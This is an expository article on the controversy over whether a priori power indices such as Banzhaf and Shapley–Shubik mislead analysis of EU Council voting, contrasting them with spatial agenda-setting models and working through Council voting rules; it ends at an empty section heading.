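# Do a priori power indices mislead the design of institutions? The Garrett–Tsebelis controversy over the EU Council

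## How the EU Council votes and how voting power is measured

A power index is a number that expresses how much influence a voting rule gives to one member of a voting body. The calculation uses only the number of votes each member has and the number a proposal needs to pass. It leaves out what the members want, who their allies are and who wrote the proposal. Scholars call what the index measures a priori voting power, as distinct from actual voting power, which also depends on these factors. Since the 1940s, mathematicians, lawyers and political scientists have applied such indices to American legislatures, the International Monetary Fund and, most often, the Council of the European Union. The political scientists Garrett and Tsebelis (1996), in *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism*, argued that the indices are misleading when applied to the Council. Others replied that a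 power index is exactly what the designer of a constitution needs, and the debate lasted about a decade.

### The Council and its 1995 rule

Three institutions make EU law. The Council, or Council of Ministers, brings together one representative of each national government. The Commission, which had 20 members in 1995, drafts nearly all legislation, and the treaties require its members to be independent. The Council can ask the Commission for a proposal but can seldom legislate without one. Voters in each member state directly elect the European Parliament, which had 626 seats in 1995. Under some procedures Parliament could only give advice, and under others it could amend or block a law.

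On some subjects the Council must be unanimous. On many others it needs a qualified majority, a level of support higher than half. The rule at the centre of the dispute took effect on 1 January 1995, when Austria, Finland and Sweden joined and the membership rose to 15. The European Communities' *Documents concerning the accession of the Republic of Austria* (1996) set out the weights:

| Member states | Votes each |
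|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy, United Kingdom | 10 |
| Spain | 8 |
| Belgium, Greece, Netherlands, Portugal | 5 |
| Austria, Sweden | 4 |
| Denmark, Finland, Ireland | 3 |
| Luxembourg | 2 |

The weights added up to 87, and a Commission proposal needed 62 votes to pass, about 71 per cent. When the Council acted without a Commission proposal, the 62 votes also had to come from at least ten members. The weights rose with population but far more slowly. Germany had five times as many votes as Luxembourg and roughly 200 times as many people. Blocking a proposal took 26 votes. Three of the four largest states could do that together, but two needed six more votes from other members.

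The negotiators had originally set the threshold at 64 votes, not 62, because they expected Norway to join with three votes. After Norwegians voted against membership, David Davis, answering a parliamentary question for the British Foreign Office in Hansard (1994), explained that the Council would remove Norway's votes and lower the threshold by two. Davis also mentioned the Ioannina decision, a political agreement about minorities of 23 to 25 votes. These were too small to block a proposal, but the Council undertook to look for a wider agreement when one of them objected. CVCE's *Evolution of qualified majority voting in the Council*, a table by a research centre in Luxembourg, shows a threshold of between 70 and 72 per cent of the votes at every enlargement from 1958 to 1995. Governments reset the existing members' weights only once in that period, in 1973, and at later enlargements they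 only added votes for the new members.

### Four measures of a voting rule

Take a body of n members, each of whom votes yes or no, with no abstentions. There are 2ⁿ possible patterns of votes, and the voting rule sorts them into those that pass the proposal and those that defeat it. If ω is the number of patterns that pass, the passage probability is

A = ω / 2ⁿ

The power of a collectivity to act is the chance that a proposal passes when every member decides its vote by tossing a fair coin. The American sociologist James Coleman introduced this measure in 1971. It describes the body as a whole, and a high value means only that the rule makes proposals easy to pass.

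The Banzhaf measure describes a single member. The votes of all the other members can fall in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. In some of these the member is pivotal, which means that a change of its vote would change the result. If ηᵢ is the number of such cases for member i, the Banzhaf measure is

ψᵢ = ηᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹

The Penrose measure, as many writers call it, is the probability that a member is pivotal when all the others vote by independent coin tosses. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace it to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist who had the new United Nations in mind. Penrose reasoned that a powerful voter should be on the winning side more often than a weak one. But a voter whose vote never matters still wins half the time by luck, so he counted only the excess over one half. Twice that excess equals the probability of being pivotal. Most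 scholars overlooked the paper for decades. From 1965 John Banzhaf, an American lawyer worried about weighted voting in US legislatures, independently arrived at much the same idea.

The Banzhaf index rescales the measures so that they add up to 1:

βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

The game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had meanwhile published a different index in 1954. Imagine the members joining a coalition one at a time, in every possible order. There are n! orders, and in each of them exactly one member turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The Shapley–Shubik index of member i is the share of orders in which member i does so:

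φᵢ = Σ (s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!

The sum runs over every winning coalition that would lose without member i, and s is the number of members in that coalition. The first factorial is the number of ways to order the members who join before i, and the second is the number of ways to order those who join after.

Napel and Widgrén (2011), in *Strategic vs. Non-strategic Voting Power in the EU Council of Ministers*, interpret both formulas in terms of the probability that each member votes yes. For the Banzhaf measure, each member votes yes with probability one half, independently of the others. For the Shapley–Shubik index, each proposal has a general level of appeal, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and every member votes yes with that probability. Near-unanimous votes are therefore much more common in the second model. The two measures also come from different ideas of power. Shapley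 and Shubik had in mind a prize that the winners divide, whereas Penrose and Banzhaf cared only about whether the proposal passes. Defenders of power indices later relied heavily on this distinction.

### The Council of 1958, worked through

The Council of the European Economic Community began with six members, few enough to calculate their voting power by hand. Germany, France and Italy held 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A Commission proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

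Every state except Luxembourg had an even number of votes, and the threshold of 12 was also even. Combinations of the other five states could reach 10 or 12 votes but never 11, so Luxembourg's single vote could never bring a coalition up to the threshold. Bilal and Hosli (1999) point out in *Connected Coalition Formation and Voting Power in the Council* that this left Luxembourg with no influence over the result.

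It is therefore enough to count the patterns among the other five states and double the result, since Luxembourg can vote either way. A proposal passes if all three large states support it, whatever Belgium and the Netherlands do, which gives four patterns. It also passes if exactly two of the large states and both Belgium and the Netherlands support it, which gives three more. Doubling these seven gives 14 of the 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns, so the passage probability is 14/64, or about 0.22. *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union* (2026), a study of possible reforms to the present rule, puts the share of winning coalitions in today's Council of 27 at 13.2 per cent.

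France is pivotal when Germany and Italy both vote yes and at least one of the middle-sized states votes no (three patterns), or when only one of Germany and Italy votes yes but both middle-sized states do (two patterns). Luxembourg can vote either way in each of these five patterns, so France is pivotal in 10 of the 32 ways the others can vote. Belgium is pivotal only when exactly two large states and the Netherlands vote yes, which happens in 6 of the 32.

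The Shapley–Shubik index also takes into account the order in which members join a coalition. Luxembourg never changes the outcome, so it can be left out, and the other five members can join in 120 orders. Belgium is pivotal, meaning that it completes a winning coalition, only if it comes fourth, after the Netherlands and two of the large states. There are three ways to choose the two large states and six ways to order the first three members, so Belgium is pivotal in 18 of the 120 orders, or 0.150. The same holds for the Netherlands. The three large states split the remaining 84 orders equally, so each is pivotal in 28 of the 120, or 0.233.

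| Member in 1958 | Share of votes | Banzhaf measure | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 0.235 | 10/32 = 0.313 | 0.238 | 0.233 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 0.118 | 6/32 = 0.188 | 0.143 | 0.150 |
| Luxembourg | 0.059 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the 1973 enlargement, Luxembourg held almost 6 per cent of the Council's votes but had no voting power. This is the standard example of the difference between votes and voting power, and it is hard to imagine that the treaty's drafters intended it. The enlargement gave Luxembourg 2 votes out of 58, a smaller share than before, but its voting power on the Banzhaf measure rose from 0 to about 0.02. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) show in *A Priori Voting Power* that in 1981 Luxembourg, with 2 votes, had exactly the same power as Denmark or Ireland, with 3, because the extra vote could never change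 the outcome.

*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018), a study of the treaty text, notes that the simple threshold of 12 votes applied only to proposals from the Commission. Other decisions by weighted vote also needed the support of four states. Under that stricter rule, Luxembourg was pivotal in one case, when the three large states voted yes and the two middle-sized ones voted no, which gives it a Banzhaf measure of 1/32. The study also finds that if Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg first settled on a common position by majority vote and then cast their five votes together, Luxembourg's Banzhaf measure would be 0.1875, the same as that of the other two. There is good historical reason to think that the three did coordinate. The figure of zero is therefore correct for the simple threshold, but may poorly describe Luxembourg's influence in the 1960s. Much of the later dispute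 is about whether to measure the power a voting rule gives a state or the influence the state has in practice.

Passage probability matters in its own right because a member can have much power to block proposals but little power to get them passed. Coleman defined a separate measure for each. A member's power to prevent action is the probability that it is pivotal given that the proposal passes, and its power to initiate action is the probability that it is pivotal given that the proposal fails. In the 1958 Council, France was pivotal in 10 of the 14 voting patterns that passed a proposal and in 10 of the 50 that defeated one. Its consent was therefore necessary in 71 per cent of successful votes, but it could have rescued only 20 per cent of the failures. For Belgium the figures are 43 and 12 per cent. A high threshold gives members more power to block proposals than to get them passed,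 which cannot be seen from the Banzhaf measure alone.

The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices always add up to 1 across members, so they can be used to compare members under one rule but not to tell whether a member gains or loses power when the rule changes. In a committee of three with one vote each, every member's Banzhaf measure is 1/2 under simple majority and 1/4 under unanimity, but both indices are 1/3 in either case. When Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, Ireland's Banzhaf index rose from 0.041 to 0.046, while its Banzhaf measure fell slightly, from 0.0508 to 0.0498. Ireland had become weaker, but by less than most of the other members.

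The power of an alliance also cannot be found by adding its members' measures. In 1958 the Banzhaf measures of France, Germany and Belgium summed to 0.8125. If the three had agreed always to vote together, they would have acted as a single voter with 10 votes. This voter would have been pivotal in 6 of the 8 ways the other three states could vote, giving it a Banzhaf measure of 0.75.

For the 1995 Council the same method is laborious by hand, since 15 members produce 32,768 voting patterns. Felsenthal and Machover give Banzhaf measures of 0.113 for each of the four largest states, 0.093 for Spain and 0.023 for Luxembourg. The corresponding Banzhaf indices, 0.112, 0.092 and 0.023, are close to each state's share of the 87 votes, without the gross anomalies of the first Council.

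### The rival tool: the spatial model

Unlike a power index, the spatial model that the critics preferred takes policies into account. It places the possible policies on a line, for example from less to more European integration, and gives each actor an ideal point, the policy that actor likes best. An actor prefers whichever of two policies is nearer to its ideal point. The status quo, the policy that stays in force if no proposal passes, is also a point on the line.

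Garrett and Tsebelis use a simplified Council of seven governments with one vote each, in which a qualified majority is five votes, close to the real threshold of about five-sevenths. If the governments' ideal points are at 1 through 7 and the status quo is at 1, any proposal for more integration wins support from the integrationist end first. Governments 7, 6, 5 and 4 are easier to persuade, and the fifth vote has to come from government 3. All five votes are necessary, but government 3's is the hardest of the five to win, and users of the spatial model call only a member in this position pivotal.

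The outcome now depends on who writes the proposal. If government 3 writes it, the policy moves to 3, and governments 4 to 7 vote in favour because they prefer 3 to 1. Suppose instead that someone outside the Council writes it and wants as much integration as possible, and that the governments can only accept the text or keep the status quo. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) is the classic treatment of such take-it-or-leave-it offers. Its example is the local budget referendum, in which officials propose a level of spending and the voters approve it or fall back on a fixed alternative.

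The author of such an offer has only to leave the pivotal member no worse off than before. Government 3 is two steps away from the status quo at 1. It is also two steps away from 5, so it will accept any proposal up to that point, and the author proposes 5 or a shade less. In general, if the pivotal member's ideal point is p and the status quo q lies to its left, the furthest policy it will accept is

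2p − q

An author whose ideal point lies between the status quo and this limit can propose that point and get it. The worse the status quo is for the pivotal member, the further the author can move policy past that member's ideal point. With q at 2 the limit is 4, while with q at 3 the pivotal member already has its ideal policy and nothing changes. In the first example, the voting rule and the preferences stay the same, and the policy shifts from 3 to 5 solely because a different actor writes the proposal.

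The Commission's position is similar but not identical. Napel and Widgrén describe the consultation procedure, the oldest of the EU's legislative procedures. The Commission sends a proposal to the Council, which can accept it by qualified majority, amend it only unanimously, or reject it. The Commission is thus an agenda setter, an actor who can make a proposal that is harder to amend than to accept. The possibility of amendment reduces its power whenever all the governments would prefer the same alternative. In the seven-government example it makes no difference, because government 1 is content with the status quo and refuses every change.

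An agenda setter may also be able to make more than one offer. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, model a setter who can make a series of proposals, each adapted to the policy the previous vote left in place. When the range of possible policies is rich enough, the setter gets its favourite outcome whatever the initial status quo, even though the voters foresee this.

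A spatial model requires more information than a power index. Its user has to specify the ideal points, the status quo and who makes the proposal, and most of this is unknown when governments sign a treaty meant to last for decades. But the treaty itself gives the Commission the right of proposal, so a designer who leaves that right out is ignoring a known rule, not just preferences that may change. Leaving out preferences and leaving out the right of proposal therefore need separate defences, and the participants in the controversy did not always distinguish the two.

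### The dispute in outline, 1996 to 2005

By the mid-1990s, many studies had applied power indices to the Council, including work by Madeleine Hosli and Mika Widgrén. Garrett and Tsebelis attacked this literature in the spring 1996 issue of *International Organization*, arguing that it ignored both the governments' policy preferences and the EU's legislative procedures.

The *Journal of Theoretical Politics* published a symposium on the subject in July 1999. Garrett and Tsebelis restated their case against the indices. Jan-Erik Lane and Sven Berg defended the indices in one article, Manfred Holler and Widgrén did so in another, and Garrett and Tsebelis replied. In the same volume, Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt proposed an index of strategic power, which measures power from the predicted outcome of a game with preferences, proposals and votes.

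Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, whose book on measuring voting power appeared in 1998, commented on the symposium in the same journal in 2001. Garrett and Tsebelis replied in the pages that followed with what they called in their title "even more reasons" to resist power indices.

Others had joined the debate by 2003. Axel Moberg, writing as a practitioner, had objected in 2002 that the Council looks for consensus even where the treaty allows a vote, and Hosli and Machover replied. Max Albert objected on more philosophical grounds to the assumption that every pattern of votes is equally likely, and Felsenthal and Machover replied to him. In 2004 and 2005, Stefan Napel and Widgrén published further work on strategic power, in which a member's power is its effect on the policy that a spatial game predicts.

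## The case against power indices: Garrett and Tsebelis

The studies that Garrett and Tsebelis attacked in 1996 had mostly concluded that the governments of large states have more influence in the Council than those of small ones, but not in proportion to their votes. Madeleine Hosli, whose 1993 article was their main example, had added that the large states lost relative power at every enlargement. Garrett and Tsebelis believed that power indices systematically overestimate the influence of governments with extreme preferences, above all the British, and underestimate that of governments nearer the centre, such as Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

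Hosli knew that some coalitions were more likely than others, and noted, for example, that Denmark and the United Kingdom often wanted similar things. But she treated preferences as a supplement, to be considered after calculating each government's power, when asking what it would use that power for. Garrett and Tsebelis replied that preferences also affect how much power a government has, so the calculation must include them.

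### Coalitions of neighbours

Their example is the seven-government Council, in which five votes pass a proposal. Seven governments can form 21 five-member coalitions. Each government belongs to 15 of them, and every member is pivotal because the coalition would lose without its vote. Each government therefore holds 15 of the 105 pivotal positions, or 1/7. Since the votes are equal, any index that uses only the voting rule would give the same answer.

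If the governments sit at points 1 to 7 on the integration line, governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 can never pass a proposal without government 5. Garrett and Tsebelis write this coalition as 12346. If the status quo lies to the left of government 1, all five members want to move policy to the right. So does government 5, which sits between governments 4 and 6, and the others cannot stop it from voting yes. The same thing happens in the other direction if the status quo lies to the right of government 6. If the status quo lies between governments 1 and 6, no proposal can satisfy both, because government 1 wants to move policy left and government 6 wants to move it right. The index therefore counts 12346 as one of 21 equally likely coalitions even though its real probability is zero.

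A connected coalition includes everyone whose position lies between those of its members. The idea came from the study of cabinets. William Riker predicted in 1962 that parties would form the smallest coalitions able to win, and Robert Axelrod later added the condition that the partners be neighbours. Parties forming a cabinet can keep a willing neighbour out, and have reason to, because fewer partners means more ministries for each. But the Council has no ministries to share, and any government can vote for any proposal it likes.

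Only three of the 21 coalitions are connected: 12345, 23456 and 34567. Governments 3, 4 and 5 belong to all three, governments 2 and 6 to two, and governments 1 and 7 to one. Dividing each government's memberships by the total of 15 gives the shares in the second row below.

| Coalitions counted | Gov. 1 | Gov. 2 | Gov. 3 | Gov. 4 | Gov. 5 | Gov. 6 | Gov. 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |
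| 12345, 23456, 34567 | 1/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 | 3/15 | 3/15 | 2/15 | 1/15 |
| 12345, 34567 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 2/10 | 2/10 | 2/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

The last row corrects an oversight, since the argument against 12346 also rules out 23456. Each government votes for the proposal or the status quo, whichever is nearer, so the governments divide at the midpoint between the two. A proposal to the right of the status quo that wins government 2's vote also wins government 7's, and a proposal to the left that wins government 6's vote also wins government 1's. Coalition 23456 therefore always gains a sixth member. With 23456 excluded, each of the three central governments still has twice the share of each other government. The bias the critics complained of is real in this example, but its size depends on which coalitions the analyst admits.

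Garrett and Tsebelis also object, less convincingly, that power indices leave out coalitions of six or seven governments, which are common in practice. The Banzhaf measure does include the vote patterns in which six or seven governments vote yes, but no government is pivotal in them because the proposal would still pass if any one of them switched to no.

The argument about neighbours also holds when policies differ on more than one dimension. Emissions rules, for instance, can differ both in how strict they are and in how much national variation they permit, so each government's ideal point is a point on a plane. A vote between a proposal and the status quo divides the plane along a straight line, with all the proposal's supporters on one side. If three governments at the corners of a triangle support the proposal, so does any government inside the triangle, because the whole triangle lies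 on their side of the line. The critics prove a version of this result and extend it to larger coalitions and more dimensions. In their illustration, six governments stand at the corners of a hexagon and a seventh stands inside. A power index counts all six of the five-member coalitions that exclude the seventh government, but only one of them can form, and none can if the seventh government moves slightly.

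A government whose preferences lie near the middle belongs to more coalitions because others happen to agree with it. A separate dispute later arose over whether to call that power or luck.

### How stable are national preferences?

A defender of power indices could reply that if governments' positions changed from issue to issue, each government would be central on some issues and extreme on others, and the advantages would even out over many votes. The defender could then accept the argument about neighbours and still use a power index as the best available estimate across all EU business.

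Garrett and Tsebelis raise this objection themselves and reject it. Governments, they write, do not move like gas molecules in a container, where any two may be close together at any moment. Britain and Germany had ten votes each, and so the same power index, but nearly every observer described Britain as isolated ever since it joined, because its politicians and voters cared so much about national sovereignty. Richer northern states regularly opposed poorer southern ones, as when Spain demanded funds during the Maastricht negotiations to offset the costs of monetary union. The index treats Austria, Finland and Sweden, which joined in 1995, as equally likely to side with Germany or with Britain, but Garrett and Tsebelis expected them to strengthen Germany and weaken Britain further.

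This is good evidence that preferences in the 1990s were not random, but weaker evidence about how widely the patterns held or how long they would last. The critics relied on journalism and scholarly commentary rather than a count of votes, and British attachment to sovereignty presumably mattered more in treaty negotiations than in a vote on food labelling.

### Who writes the final text

Hosli had studied only the Council, arguing that it took the final decision on legislation. Garrett and Tsebelis replied that the right to make a proposal that is hard to amend matters at least as much as the right to reject one. To show this, they again used the line of seven governments and derived the outcome under each EU procedure.

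They put the status quo at 1, the ideal point of the least integrationist government. From 1966 until the mid-1980s, under the Luxembourg compromise, governments in effect decided everything unanimously, so the most reluctant government determined the pace of integration. The critics assumed that the Commission and the European Parliament both wanted more integration than any government, placing both to the right of 7. They also assumed that everyone knows everyone else's preferences by the last stage of a procedure and that a failed proposal does not come back, so a government will accept any proposal it prefers to the status quo.

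| Procedure | Who writes the final text | Pivotal government | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Council | 1 | 1 |
| Consultation | Commission | 3 | just short of 5 |
| Cooperation | Parliament, if the Commission agrees | 3 | just short of 5 |
| Codecision, 1993 version | Council | 3 | 3 |

Under unanimity, government 1 already has the policy it likes best and refuses every change. The Commission may have the formal right to propose, but it needs all seven votes to pass its text, and the same seven votes could rewrite it. Parliament also had to assent on some subjects, such as the admission of new members, but this makes no difference here because a Parliament to the right of 7 will never block a step towards integration that government 1 accepts.

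Under consultation, the Commission can in effect make the Council a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because government 1 blocks any amendment. The Commission builds a coalition of governments 3 to 7 and proposes a point just to the left of 5, the furthest point that government 3 will accept.

The Single European Act, a treaty revision that took effect in 1987, added the cooperation procedure, mainly for laws creating the single market. The procedure allowed Parliament to amend the text the Council adopted at first reading. If the Commission took over the amendment, the Council could accept it by qualified majority but could change it only unanimously. Tsebelis had called this conditional agenda-setting power in 1994, because Parliament can write the text only if the Commission agrees. On the line of seven, Parliament and the Commission want the same policy, and the outcome is again just short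 of 5.

The economist Peter Moser doubted that Parliament had gained any such power. He argued that the Commission remains the agenda setter throughout because only it can introduce a proposal. Bernard Steunenberg made a similar point, that Parliament can at most narrow the range of policies the Commission can choose from. In *More on the European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter*, Tsebelis (1996) replied that Moser's conclusions came from assuming a single dimension and complete information, and from misunderstanding the strategic effect of the treaty article that requires unanimity for amendments to a Commission proposal. But the line of seven governments also has a single dimension, and complete information at the last stage, and Moser has a point there. The Commission gets the same result under cooperation as under consultation, when Parliament can only give advice. Parliament's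 right to amend can matter only if Parliament and the Commission disagree, or if something changes after the Commission has made its proposal.

### Car emissions and workplace safety

Garrett and Tsebelis cited as evidence the exhaust limits for small cars that the Community adopted in 1989 under the cooperation procedure, a case they took from a book on the European Parliament by Francis Jacobs, Richard Corbett and Michael Shackleton. The Council had agreed on weaker limits than Parliament wanted. Parliament's environment committee drafted amendments to tighten them to the level of the United States and Sweden. Before the final vote, members of Parliament warned the Commission that they would reject the whole text unless it accepted the amendments, which it then did. The Council could have overridden a rejection only unanimously, and some governments sided with Parliament.

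The Council then had three months to accept the stricter limits by qualified majority, change them by unanimous vote, or let the law lapse. A unanimous vote was hopeless because at least three governments agreed with Parliament. Letting the law lapse would have left carmakers with a divided market and no idea which standards to prepare for. "A reluctant majority", as Jacobs and his co-authors call it, adopted the stricter limits, at a cost they put at about £300 per small car.

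In the critics' view, this majority behaved exactly as government 3 does when it accepts a proposal at 5. It would have preferred weaker limits, but it preferred these limits to no law at all. The case shows how whoever writes the final text can take advantage of a bad status quo. Garrett and Tsebelis acknowledge that it fits the assumed line-up less well, since Parliament had to threaten the Commission, with which it was supposed to agree.

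Hubschmid and Moser (1997), in *The Co‐operation Procedure in the EU*, offer another explanation of the same vote. They argue that Parliament can push through amendments only when the constraint it faces changes during the procedure, and they find that this accounts for its success on car emissions. On the line of seven, if the Commission has already proposed as much as government 3 will accept, Parliament can gain nothing more unless government 3 becomes willing to accept more before the procedure ends. The economic historian Ballor looks beyond the vote and credits Europe's common emissions standards to a process that involved both public authorities and private firms during the creation of the single market.

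The case was also atypical. Arp (1992), in *The European Parliament in European Community Environmental Policy*, summed up earlier research as showing that Parliament had some notable successes and piecemeal influence, but that the Commission and the Council plainly disregarded it on many occasions. The critics remark that nobody in the episode made anything like a power-index calculation, but few users of the indices would have expected one, since an index does not forecast how a particular vote will go.

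Their other case concerns three directives on health and safety at work from 1989 and 1990. The researcher Volker Eichener judged the level of protection to be at least as high as in the strictest of the 12 member states. To explain this, Garrett and Tsebelis move governments 4 to 7 close together around point 4. Government 3 will still accept anything up to 5, so policy can end at 5, further than any government wanted to go. But all seven would then prefer 4 to 5, and a unanimous Council could amend the text to 4. Garrett and Tsebelis suggest that governments 1 and 2 refuse to help because they want to be on record at home as having opposed any increase in regulation. This is hard to reconcile with their reason for ruling out coalition 12346. There they argued that, because Council votes were secret, governments would not vote against their own preferences to impress domestic audiences.

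### Did Parliament lose by gaining a veto?

The Maastricht Treaty replaced cooperation with codecision for single-market laws and extended codecision to new subjects such as public health and consumer protection. If the Council refused Parliament's amendments, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side tried to agree on a joint text. If the committee failed, the Council could put forward its own final text, which became law unless an absolute majority of Parliament voted it down.

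This reversed the positions of the two institutions, so Parliament now received the take-it-or-leave-it offer. A Parliament to the right of 7 accepts anything better than the status quo at 1, so the outcome depends on which text the coalition 34567 chooses. Government 3 rules out anything beyond 5, and none of the five wants less than 3. Government 4 might hold out for its own ideal point if the others believed its threat. The critics think it more reasonable to expect government 3 to get its way, because its vote is the hardest to win, and they put the outcome at 3. This last step rests on a judgement about bargaining inside the Council and does not follow from the procedure.

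Garrett and Tsebelis concluded that the Maastricht Treaty had weakened Parliament and that integration would slow. Nearly everyone else believed the opposite, including Émile Noël, a former secretary-general of the Commission, who thought the treaty had tipped the institutional balance in Parliament's favour. Garrett and Tsebelis could not yet test their prediction, because codecision had been in force only since November 1993.

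They acknowledged that the result depends on the status quo. By the end of 1992 the Community had passed more than 600 single-market measures, so on that subject the status quo already lay well to the right. Parliament's veto then becomes valuable because it can block any attempt to undo existing law. They also imagined voters electing a Parliament more sceptical of integration than any government. With the status quo at 7, government 5 would be pivotal, and the Council could bring policy back to 5 with Parliament's consent. The same voting rule makes government 3 decisive in one case and government 5 in the other.

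Later evidence on the prediction is mixed. In *Built on quicksand?*, a 2005 review of spatial models of EU legislation, Hörl, Warntjen and Wonka report that Amie Kreppel found Parliament's amendments more successful under codecision than under cooperation, which counts against the critics. Tsebelis and several colleagues found that amendments were equally successful in the Council under both procedures once they took account of the Commission's position. They attributed the higher rejection rate under cooperation to a Commission that was more hostile to Parliament in the early 1990s. That explanation is consistent with the critics' claim about procedures, but not with their assumption that the Commission and Parliament want the same thing.

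In 1999 the Amsterdam Treaty removed the Council's right to make a final offer, and the critics accepted that this made Parliament the Council's equal under codecision. König, Lindberg and colleagues (2007) found that Parliament won most of the conflicts that reached the conciliation committee between 1999 and 2002, and that the Commission's position still mattered there although its formal powers had shrunk. A model based only on who holds the formal right to write the final text would not predict this influence.

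The assumed line-up has attracted more criticism than any other part of the model. Christophe Crombez instead assumed that EU politics runs from economic left to right, with the Commission and Parliament among the governments, and concluded that Parliament is stronger under codecision than under cooperation or consultation. Robert Thomson and others interviewed experts about actual proposals and found that the Commission and Parliament often took similar positions, but that the overall alignment of actors was not the one Garrett and Tsebelis assumed. Hörl and colleagues think a scale from less to more integration makes sense for treaty negotiations but doubt that it describes disputes over the fat content of chocolate or the size of health warnings on cigarette packets.

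The ranking of the procedures depends on the Commission's position. If the Commission is at point 2 and everything else stays the same, then under consultation it proposes 2, its own ideal point, and governments 2 to 7 vote for it. Under codecision, on the critics' own reading of the rules, the Council still chooses 3. Codecision now produces more integration than consultation, the reverse of the original result. The general claim that the author of the text influences the outcome still holds.

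### What the critics offer a designer

Power indices appeal to constitution makers because they turn a proposed rule into numbers. Garrett and Tsebelis want the designer to ask instead who makes the final proposal, to whom, and what majority can accept or amend it. The designer then lists the veto players, whose agreement is necessary to change policy, and establishes what happens if they do not agree. Given everyone's likely preferences, the designer can work out what policy each version of the rules would produce and choose between the versions accordingly. Garrett and Tsebelis add that governments must already reason this way if they are to choose rationally between treaties, since nobody can prefer one set of institutions to another without some idea of what effects each will have.

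*The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union* (Tsebelis and Garrett, 2001) extended the analysis to what happens after a law has passed. The Commission implements EU law and the Court of Justice interprets it, and both can shift policy towards their own preferences as long as the legislators cannot agree to correct them. They therefore have more freedom when new laws are harder to pass.

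On the line of seven, for example, if five votes can change policy, the Council will correct any policy to the left of 3 or to the right of 5, but it cannot agree to move a policy between those points. Officials and judges are free within that range. Under unanimity, the range runs from 1 to 7. If the rule is five votes plus the consent of a Parliament to the right of 7, the Council can no longer move policy back to the left, and the range runs from 3 to Parliament's ideal point.

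A defender of the indices could say that passage probability already captures much of this. In the seven-member Council, that probability is 29/128, or about 0.23, with a threshold of five votes, and 1/128 under unanimity. But it measures only how hard it is to legislate. It does not show which policies are safe from correction, or that Parliament's veto protects moves in only one direction.

Tsebelis and Garrett used the argument to divide EU history into three periods. Before 1987 the Council passed few laws, so the Commission had little to implement, and the Court did most to advance integration through its interpretations of the founding treaty, which only a unanimous treaty revision could reverse. After 1987 qualified majority voting made legislating easier, which restricted the Court's freedom to interpret ordinary laws and made the Commission the main driver of integration. Once Parliament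 became a full partner, deadlock with the Council grew more likely, and the Commission and the Court regained discretion.

They also maintained that governments generally know what they are doing when they sign treaties and tend to correct mistaken details later, as they did with codecision. Hix, in *Constitutional agenda-setting through discretion in rule interpretation*, explains that reform differently. He describes the Maastricht rules as incomplete contracts, signed by governments with imperfect information, and argues that Parliament won its new powers at Amsterdam by exploiting its discretion in interpreting them. If so, the text of a treaty does not fully determine who controls the final proposal, and a designer who follows the critics' method must anticipate both what each institution will want and how it will interpret its powers.

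### "Congenital" faults

By 1999 users of power indices had begun to adapt them, for instance by making some coalitions likelier than others or by adding the Commission and Parliament as extra voters. Later that year, Bilal and Hosli used the structure of national industries to judge which states were likely to become allies, while keeping the Banzhaf index as their measure. In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) called such efforts ingenious but considered them futile. They argued that attempts to include preferences gave unstable and misleading results, and that no index, however sophisticated, could represent the strategic side of the procedures. They called these faults "congenital", a word they had applied in 1996 to the school of thought that explains European integration by bargaining between governments.

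The critics objected to power indices because the indices belong to cooperative game theory, which starts from a list of the coalitions that can win. They wanted non-cooperative game theory, which specifies the order of moves and what each player knows and can choose at each move. Tsebelis and Garrett (1996), in *Agenda-Setting Power, Power Indexes, and Decision-Making in the European Union*, had already presented the two approaches as rival frameworks for studying EU legislation.

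The two versions of codecision show why the difference matters. Under both the Maastricht and the Amsterdam rules, a law needed a qualified majority in the Council and the consent of Parliament. The winning coalitions were practically the same, so any index calculated from them gives each government and each institution practically the same power under both. But the Maastricht rules let the Council make the final offer, and the critics expected policy to end at the ideal point of the Council's pivotal government. Under the Amsterdam rules, a joint committee drafted a text that neither side could amend, and the critics expected a compromise roughly halfway between the Council and Parliament. An analyst could adjust the coalition probabilities until an index reflected this difference, but would first have to work out the difference by other means.

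This is the strongest part of the case against power indices because it requires only that the order of moves sometimes affects the result. It does not depend on Britain being isolated or on the Commission standing to the right of 7. Jan-Erik Lane and Sven Berg, and Manfred Holler and Mika Widgrén, largely conceded the point in the 1999 symposium. In *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) regarded the concession as enough to condemn the whole research programme. Their opponents still defended the indices, arguing that someone designing an institution cannot know the future preferences on which a spatial model depends, and that a measure of the voting rule alone is the better tool for this purpose. The critics objected in turn to how such a measure represents uncertainty.

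## The case for measuring the voting rule alone: Felsenthal, Machover and other defenders

The six governments that signed the Treaty of Rome in 1957 divided the Council's votes among themselves without knowing what their successors would want. Eight years later France, by then under Charles de Gaulle, boycotted the Council, partly to prevent a move to majority voting. Holler and Nurmi (2013), in *An Introduction to Power, Voting, and Voting Power*, use the treaty to explain why some scholars valued power indices for leaving preferences out. Someone designing an institution does not know its future members' preferences, and often should not take them into account anyway.

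### Rules that outlast governments

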